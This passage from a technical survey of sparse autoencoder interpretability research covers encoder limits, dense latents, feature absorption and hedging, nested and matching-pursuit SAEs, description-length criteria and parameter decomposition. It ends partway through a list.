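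SpaDE replaces the earlier assumptions with the assumption that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. It also gives up part of the linearity assumption. Because the strengths add up to 1, one latent can gain strength only if others lose it. Representing a longer activation in the same direction requires another prototype farther out, so intensity is no longer simply the length along one atom. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE can split a concept into over-specialised latents, as it did with one of the six clusters. They present SpaDE as an example of designing an SAE from known geometry, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

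### Codes that the encoder misses

A failure like the one on the inner clusters could come from the encoder or the dictionary. The dictionary might contain suitable atoms even if the encoder cannot activate them on the right inputs.

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in a plane, 120° apart, and every activation is a sum of at most two of them with positive strengths. Each activation then has exactly one correct code, because it lies between two neighbouring atoms or along one of them. The first atom contributes to activations up to 120° away on either side, so the correct receptive field for its latent is a 240° wedge. A ReLU latent covers only a half-space, so it must be wrong on some inputs even with a perfect dictionary.

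O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. They assume that at least two features can be active together, and that the activation space has fewer dimensions than there are features but enough for compressed sensing to recover the codes. Under these assumptions, an encoder with one linear layer followed by a fixed nonlinearity σ cannot recover every code. The linear layer's outputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the code space, and applying σ to them cannot produce every sparse combination of features. The proof only rules out recovering all sparse combinations, so an encoder might still succeed on a network that uses only some of them.

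The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code. Amortising here means replacing a separate optimisation for every input with one learned function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

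Researchers can measure the gap by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and recomputing each code with an optimiser. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, the optimiser recovered the features' strengths best. An encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) also did nearly 10% better than the standard SAE encoder. The gap grew in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

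A poor result from an SAE is therefore not enough to reject its dictionary, or the idea of a sparse linear dictionary. But the encoder also affects which dictionary training finds. When O'Neill and colleagues withheld the true dictionary, an MLP encoder and full sparse coding both learned atoms that matched the true ones about 10% better than the SAE's.

They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on one layer of GPT-2. To score a latent, they asked one language model to explain it from its ten strongest examples and asked another to use the explanation to predict which new examples would activate it. The results were as follows:

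| Encoder | Reconstruction error (share of variance) | Mean active latents | Median F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding by optimisation | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

The MLP's result is evidence that an encoder need not be simple to find interpretable features. But the sparse coding result does not fit the rule that better inference gives clearer latents. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the sparse coding result to poor training and say the MLP's advantage also needs explaining. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

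Bricken and colleagues worry that a strong encoder might recover features that the network itself cannot read. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to weak encoders excessive, because activations are the product of many layers of computation. The scores also don't show whether this happens, because a latent can be easy to explain even if the network doesn't use it. Only an intervention on the network could show whether it does.

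### Concepts that need several latents

Hindupur and colleagues scored latents one at a time, but a concept may be easy to find from several latents together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. It defines a concept as a set of points in activation space, and counts a group of latents as active only when every latent in the group is active.

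The conditions for separating a concept use the convex hull of a set, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. One ReLU latent can separate a concept if the concept's convex hull does not touch the convex hull of everything else. For a group of latents, the concept's convex hull only has to be free of points from outside the concept.

The inner clusters of the earlier experiment fail the first condition but meet the second. If one latent's half-space contains an inner cluster and its left-hand outer neighbour, and another's contains the same inner cluster and its right-hand outer neighbour, only the inner cluster activates both latents. But no group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept that forms a ring around another concept, because any group that is active on the whole ring is also active inside it.

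Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in trained SAEs. On a synthetic cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, while a group of seven reached 0.887. With TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. But a concept can need a group of latents even when its shape is simple. One ReLU SAE needed three latents to raise F1 from 0.475 to 0.996 on a cluster that a single half-space could have separated, because none of the trained boundaries was in the right place.

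They also tested ten classes of photographs and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews. With ReLU, a group of latents scored best for 13 of these 15 concepts. But when ReLU and TopK were compared, a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of the 15. Competition between latents gives a TopK latent several boundaries, so one TopK latent can represent a concept that would otherwise need a group.

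These results weaken the conclusion that a ReLU SAE misses any concept it cannot isolate with one latent, but they offer limited help to someone who does not know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues used labels to choose each group. Without labels, a dictionary of 16,896 latents has about 143 million pairs to consider, not counting larger groups. A latent that seems to mix unrelated topics might also supply one boundary of a useful group, so a researcher who discards it for being polysemantic could lose a concept.

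A low F1 can also mean that the label doesn't match what the network represents. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that matched the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents roughly matched their letter. The latents for "b" were also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so they seem to represent something closer to "b near the start".

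### Latents that are active on much of the text

The sparsity term favours latents that are rarely active, but SAEs regularly learn some, called dense latents, that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest latents in SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and was more active late in a text, while the other was active on about 35% and was more active early. Another recurring latent responded to repetition and was active on about 20% of tokens. Many of the densest latents also had a counterpart with an almost exactly opposite atom, and the paper conjectures that such pairs are a failure of optimisation.

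In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training method. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

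They also suggest another interpretation of the opposite pairs. Suppose a network stores a token's position along a single line, with early positions on one side of zero and late positions on the other. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite atoms to cover the line. The pair would then be a correct description of one feature. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite.

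Sun and colleagues identified several jobs that dense latents do:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, which is always relevant to predicting the next token.
- Others, in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- In the layer they examined most closely, 21 latents raised or lowered the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.
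- One pair affected how confident the model's predictions were. Removing it made them more confident, and the effect shrank when the team froze the rescaling of activations, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through this rescaling.

The evidence that the network contains dense information is stronger than the evidence that each dense latent matches one of the network's features. Removing a subspace shows that something in it leads to dense latents, but not that the latents' atoms point along the network's own features. If several features are active most of the time, mixtures of them can reconstruct the activations as well as the features themselves. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some dense latents may be noisy combinations of sparse features. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Still, their results are a reason for caution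 about penalties that remove dense latents, since removing them may hide real information.

Some dense latents also seem to change their meaning from one text to another. In one text, a pair of opposite latents appeared to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair appeared to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. They asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

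For the pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure about 2–5% of continuations when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction may hold whichever topic is current, like a register in a computer. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it instead has one abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

### Reading a latent from its strongest examples

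Researchers usually label a latent or neuron by looking for a pattern among the inputs that activate it most. They then apply the label to weaker activations and to other texts, which is justified only if the meaning stays the same. The meaning changes with scale in the onion representations of the previous section, where a token's scale marks its position. The meaning of the repetition latent in GPT-2 may also vary, since *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that a random sample of its activations looked unrelated to one another.

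The problem is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the kind of sentence that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, depended on the collection they searched. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggests a clear but different label for the neuron.

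Many other neurons in the same layer behaved similarly. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held the strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples for neurons, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the random selections. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction as a feature.

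Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The four collections occupy separate regions of activation space, so the points farthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the points farthest along any direction within one collection tend to resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

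They recommend checking a label on several collections of text. O'Neill and colleagues suggest also sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths. This would be a stricter test of their own MLP latents, because the explanations for those latents relied on the ten strongest examples.

Some directions did keep a constant meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words occurred as a neuron's activation increased. Within a given collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a pattern in all four collections. This is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the patterns found in one collection were absent from at least one of the others.

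## Sparsity, the assumption that few features are active at once

Any one text has only a few of the properties that a language model can represent. A recipe rarely mentions casinos or contains HTTP requests, so the features for those properties should be inactive while a model processes it. This is the main reason to expect features to be sparse, although the dense latents described in the previous section are an exception.

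Sparsity also makes it possible to recover features from superposition, because features interfere less when fewer are active. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) gives two conditions for this: at most k features are active on any one input, and the cosine of the angle between any two feature directions is at most a small number ε.

The two conditions depend on each other. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and we read each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. An inactive feature can then produce a reading as high as kε, while an active one can read as low as 1 − (k − 1)ε. A threshold is certain to separate them only if k is less than (1 + 1/ε)/2, so an overlap of 0.1 allows five active features. This worst case assumes all the interference adds up. Compressed sensing usually assumes random directions, for which most of the interference cancels,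 so the K log(N/K) bound in the first section allows far more active features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn the directions of features as well as their strengths, and its training does this by favoring sparser codes. That bias can lead to the wrong features even when the network's features are sparse.

### What each penalty rewards

A code can be sparse because few latents are active or because their total strength is low. The L0 penalty counts the active latents, while the L1 penalty adds up their strengths. If the atoms are perpendicular, we can work out the best strength z for each latent separately. For a feature whose true strength is a, the two penalties and TopK give the following results:

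- L1 minimises (z − a)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative.
- L0 minimises (z − a)² plus a fixed charge of λ if z is not zero. This gives z = a if a² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise.
- TopK has no penalty. It gives z = a if the feature is among the k strongest, and zero otherwise.

With λ = 0.4 and k = 2, three features change as follows:

| True strength | L1 | L0 | TopK |
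|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 shrinks every strength because a small reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. The error grows with the square of the gap between z and a, so it barely rises while the gap is tiny, but the penalty falls by λ for every unit of strength removed. The two rates are equal when the gap reaches λ/2.

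An L0 penalty avoids this shrinkage but is harder to train with. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which usually don't change the number of active latents, so JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty need an approximate gradient. TopK avoids both problems but doesn't reward using fewer than k latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. This fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets simple inputs use fewer than complicated ones.

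### How a child feature absorbs its parent

All three methods can fail when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" (the child) is only ever active together with a feature for "starts with S" (the parent). Suppose the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0) for other words that start with S and (1, 1) for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

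| | Separate atoms: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Merged atom: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Code of (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code of (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| L1 cost of (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents for (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The merged atom has a lower penalty under L1 and L0. Under TopK, it leaves a latent free to represent something else. The code works only if the encoder turns the parent latent off whenever the child is present, so the parent latent comes to mean "starts with S, unless the word is short". The search recovers one of the true features incorrectly, even though they are sparse and perpendicular, because a sparser description exists.

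Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption". They prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as merging increases from none to complete. Their proof lets the merged atom be longer than the others, which reduces the penalty for (1, 1) to 1, but merging also lowers the penalty when all atoms have a fixed length.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature could appear only with another, the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and represented the other two correctly.

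Absorption can also be partial. A merged atom fixes the ratio between parent and child, so when the parent's strength varied, the parent latent stayed weakly active to correct the difference. Its activation was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the parent latent's activation still fell to 0.67 when both were present.

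The team used a spelling task to look for absorption in a real language model. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with lists of words and their first letters, each list ending in a new word, and trained linear probes to read the new word's first letter from the activation at that word. They then searched for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

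Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. When the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's atom beforehand, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues found that many first-letter latents track a slightly different property. This could explain some missed words, but it doesn't explain this one, because the missing information was in another latent's atom and the model was using it.

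Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the first letter to a later position. Absorption matters most if someone uses a latent to detect something such as deceptive behaviour, because the latent can look reliable and still miss arbitrary cases.

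### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one latent responded to tokens starting with "L" and another to tokens starting with "l". Neither had unexplained exceptions, and together they covered the letter. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting harmless if the specific latents are easy to find. But Bussmann and colleagues point out that a network may use the general concept, such as "punctuation mark", even when the dictionary only has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

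To detect splitting, researchers train a probe on the single best latent for a letter and check whether adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. Chanin and colleagues chose this threshold by inspecting examples, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it with the same first-letter task. Much of the evidence on splitting and absorption therefore comes from spelling, where the correct labels are known. The rates could differ for concepts with less clear boundaries.

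A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, because one latent may mix two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. In one example, the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.1. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is turned about 17° towards the child. It then represents a bit of both features, which the paper calls hedging.

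Reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty often fails to prevent it. Raising the L1 penalty helped when the two features had a weak positive correlation, but not when they were negatively correlated or formed a hierarchy. An SAE with one latent per feature learned both features correctly when they were correlated without a hierarchy, but with a hierarchy the extra latent leads to absorption.

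| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Specific latents replace a general one | A general latent misses cases that specific latents cover | One latent mixes correlated features |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Sparsity, when one feature implies another | Reconstruction error, when there are too few latents |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More splitting | More absorption | Less hedging |

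To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old atom had included part of a feature that now had its own atom, training should remove that part. The old atoms changed more along the new atoms' directions than along random directions. Hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because the new atoms and any changes during training are both likely to lie along the directions where activations vary most.

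In one case, the team added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. This is the parent-child relationship expected from hedging.

Changing the dictionary size therefore can't solve both problems. A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents.

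### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to prevent absorption without making the dictionary smaller. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might use only the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on up to the full set. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

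In the example of "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. If that latent is active on (1, 1), the smallest dictionary reconstructs the input as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the latent is off, the error rises to 2. Merging parent and child still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, a standard SAE absorbed the parent features, while a Matryoshka SAE kept them active whichever child was present. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories, where a standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than standard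 ones and were better at detecting and erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

The inner dictionaries are small SAEs, so they are prone to hedging, which reconstruction error does not show. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, hoping that the two effects would cancel. In a synthetic example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly.

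In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers used five nested dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including feature splitting and the detection of concepts from a few latents. But the best weights differed between two tests that should both measure the ability to remove a concept, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of parent and child features.

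Nesting also adds the assumption that general features are the most useful for reconstruction and so belong in the small dictionaries. A general feature that is rare or weak may be left out of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

### Extracting one atom at a time

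Another approach changes the encoder. Costa and colleagues argue that standard SAEs suit directions that are all nearly perpendicular, whereas a hierarchy can have a different geometry. A parent may be perpendicular to its children while the children overlap with one another. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) handles such overlaps by choosing latents in sequence:

1. Find the atom that best matches the activation.
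2. Subtract that atom's contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever is left, up to a fixed number of steps.

Suppose two features have heavily overlapping atoms, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. Projecting the activation onto each atom gives 1 and 0.8, which wrongly suggests that both features are active. Matching pursuit selects the first atom and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so it identifies only the first feature. The same procedure could in principle read the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found, in which a network has to remove one token before it can read the next.

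The procedure is greedy, however, as it chooses atoms one at a time and never revises those choices together. If both features are active at strength 1, the activation is (1.8, 0.6) and the two atoms match it equally well. If the encoder chooses the first, it assigns that atom a strength of 1.8, and the next step assigns the second only 0.36. Matching pursuit does not prevent absorption either. If the dictionary contained the merged atom for "short", the encoder would select it first, because it matches (1, 1) better than either separate atom.

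Costa and colleagues tested whether MP-SAEs learn merged atoms, using 20 synthetic features, of which three were parents with three children each. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but distorted the relations among siblings. The MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure when the overlap between siblings was low or moderate, but did worse when it was high.

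On four image models, the MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it also learned more latents that responded to both images and text, while standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each.

A larger test had less favourable results. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data well without learning the true features, apparently by using the interference between features to reduce the error. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents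 despite poor reconstruction, so hedging did not cancel out their advantage.

This weakens the evidence from the image models, because good reconstruction can come from fitting interference. It also somewhat supports Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong encoders. But the benchmark's feature directions were nearly perpendicular, even among siblings, so the benchmark did not test the overlapping geometry that MP-SAEs are designed for.

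### Whether SAEs find reasoning features

Sparsity can also favour latents that detect a simple sign of a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Several studies have looked for reasoning features by choosing latents that are more active on worked solutions than on other text. Worked solutions tend to contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also select a latent that detects those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparsity makes such latents more likely.

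Their theorem divides an activation into two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", that always lies along the same direction with strength a. The other represents everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is a random Gaussian vector spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of b². The dictionary contains exactly the right directions, and the encoder finds the best code under an L1 penalty. The average squared length that the code retains from the varying part is then at most

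b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and n is 100. L1 subtracts 0.2 from every strength. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8, but the varying part has a typical strength of only 0.1 along each direction, so most of it disappears. By the formula, the code retains at most about 5% of the varying part's squared length. With 400 directions, the limit is below 0.01%. TopK has a similar effect without shrinking the cue. With 10 active latents and 1,000 directions, it retains at most about 17% of the varying part.

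The dictionary in this theorem is perfect, so the loss comes entirely from the sparsity rule. But the varying part is also the hardest possible case, because a Gaussian vector spread evenly over many directions has no sparse description in any set of perpendicular atoms. The theorem shows what happens when a behaviour violates the sparsity assumption, but not whether reasoning violates it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

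The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data set across six language models. For each combination, the team selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became measurably more active. This range includes small effects and is based on each latent's strongest response among several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations in the main results, between 23% and 66% of latents showed a large effect.

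The team examined 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected and tried to show that the latent did not detect reasoning. The model wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased worked solutions so that the latent barely activated. None of the 248 met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

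These results are good evidence that a latent shouldn't be labelled "reasoning" just because it is more active on worked solutions. They are weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this information could be spread over many latents, mixed with cues in one latent, or stored in a non-linear form. Their passages were also only 64 tokens long, which may be too short to contain much of an argument. And Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, which might be enough to find them for latents that represent simpler concepts too.

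The team also tried increasing three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B while it answered mathematics and science questions. None improved its accuracy, and two reduced it on both sets of questions. But the team does not consider this a reliable test, because changing which words a model uses can change its scores without affecting how it reasons.

The experiments do not establish that sparsity caused these results. Choosing latents by comparing worked solutions with web text would favour latents that respond to typical phrases in almost any dictionary, because the two kinds of text differ so much in wording. Training SAEs with different sparsity levels on the same activations, and repeating the tests on each, would help separate the effect of the sparsity penalty from that of the selection method.

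## Simplicity, the preference for the shortest faithful description

A larger dictionary usually lets an SAE reconstruct activations with fewer active latents. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one atom for every activation in the data. Each code would then need only one active latent, the sparsest possible, but the dictionary would be a copy of the data. A preference for short descriptions disfavors such a dictionary because naming an atom takes more bits when there are more atoms to choose from.

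### Counting bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle quantifies this preference. Suppose we send the data as a two-part message, first a model and then the data encoded using that model. Under MDL, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. For an SAE, the decoder is the model and the codes are the encoded data.

To send one code, we have to name the active latents and give their strengths. Naming one of s latents takes log₂ s bits. If each strength takes 8 bits, a code with k active latents costs k(log₂ s + 8) bits. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well:

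| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Bits to name one latent | Bits for the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 12 | 400 |
| 65,536 | 18 | 16 | 432 |

The smaller dictionary gives the shorter code, even though the larger one gives a sparser code. The formula slightly overestimates both lengths because it counts the order in which we name the latents, which doesn't matter. Correcting for this reduces the totals to about 339 and 380 bits and leaves the ranking unchanged.

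A better code would also give shorter names to common latents. If a latent is active on a share p of inputs, the average number of bits needed to send whether it is on or off can be as low as its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is one bit when p is one half and zero when the latent is always active, since only its strength then needs to be sent. A sparsity penalty, by contrast, is largest for a latent that is always active. Description length is therefore less biased against the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

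The totals above leave out the dictionary. If activations have 768 dimensions and each number takes 8 bits, the smaller dictionary takes about 25 million bits and the larger one about 403 million. Over a billion activations, either dictionary adds less than half a bit per activation, but over a million, the larger one adds 403 bits per activation, nearly as much as the code. The totals also leave out the work of explaining the latents to a person. The larger dictionary needs 16 times as many explanations, and a latent takes the same number of bits whether its explanation is one word or a page long.

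### Choosing an SAE by description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed setting a tolerance for error and choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those within it. They leave the dictionary out of the description length because we send it only once, however many activations follow.

The paper calculates that a public SAE trained on GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and 65 active at a time, needs 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for the strength of each active latent. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but its own formula gives about 2,006. With the lower figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE because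 it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives lose nothing.

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to about the same reconstruction error and calculated the description length of each, counting roughly 5 bits per strength. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse SAEs learned atoms that looked like whole digits from the data set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

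Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, so the result suggests that minimising description length can find reusable parts where maximising sparsity would memorise examples. But these SAEs reconstructed images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the shortest description of those activations would use the same parts as the network.

Description length also gives a rule for when one latent should split into several. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or it can use three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. The table counts only the bits for whether each latent is on or off:

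| | A and B together in 1% of inputs | A and B together in 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents: average number active | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two latents: bits | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Three latents: average number active | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Three latents: bits | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Three latents always give the sparser code, but they give the shorter code only in the second column, where A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate latent for the combination.

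This rule depends on encoding each latent separately. Because both dictionaries carry the same information, a code that exploited the correlations between latents would have the same length for each. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding so that people can understand each latent without checking the others, a property they call independent additivity. The preference for one dictionary over the other therefore comes partly from what people find easy to read.

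The same requirement allows latents to form a tree in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. Encoding separate latents for "bird" and "any other animal" takes 0.896 bits on average. Encoding "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 0.884 bits. The difference is small, but it favours keeping the parent active, whereas sparsity favours absorption.

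This work uses description length to choose between trained SAEs. The SAEs are still trained with a sparsity rule, so the method can only choose among dictionaries produced by that rule.

### Which kind of simplicity

Counting active latents and counting bits are both ways to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation, and distinguish three measures:

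- Parsimony is the number of things the explanation refers to. They class the sparsity of an SAE as parsimony.
- Conciseness is the length of the explanation in bits, given some background knowledge. MDL-SAEs use this measure.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation.

The measures can disagree. In the first table above, the code with 18 latents is more parsimonious, but the one with 20 is more concise. A list of the first million digits of π is long, but a short program can produce it, so its complexity is low. No general method can compute the shortest program, so the third measure is limited to theory or approximations.

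Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but say that how to measure it in interpretability is "currently an open question". They still say that minimizing description length prevents unwanted splitting, guides the choice of dictionary size and makes the explanation unique. The two-feature and digit examples give some support for the first two claims, but neither shows that only one dictionary achieves the shortest description.

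They find more promise in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. An explanation is simpler if its proof takes less computation to check, and better if the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the real one. This ties simplicity to what the network does. But researchers do not yet know how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

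### Simple mechanisms in the weights

An SAE describes activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition instead looks for a short description of the weights that do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into a sum of components P₁, P₂ and so on. Each component is as long as θ, so it can involve many neurons in several layers.

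APD makes three demands on the components, each with its own term in the training loss:

- Faithfulness: the components must add up to the network's weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
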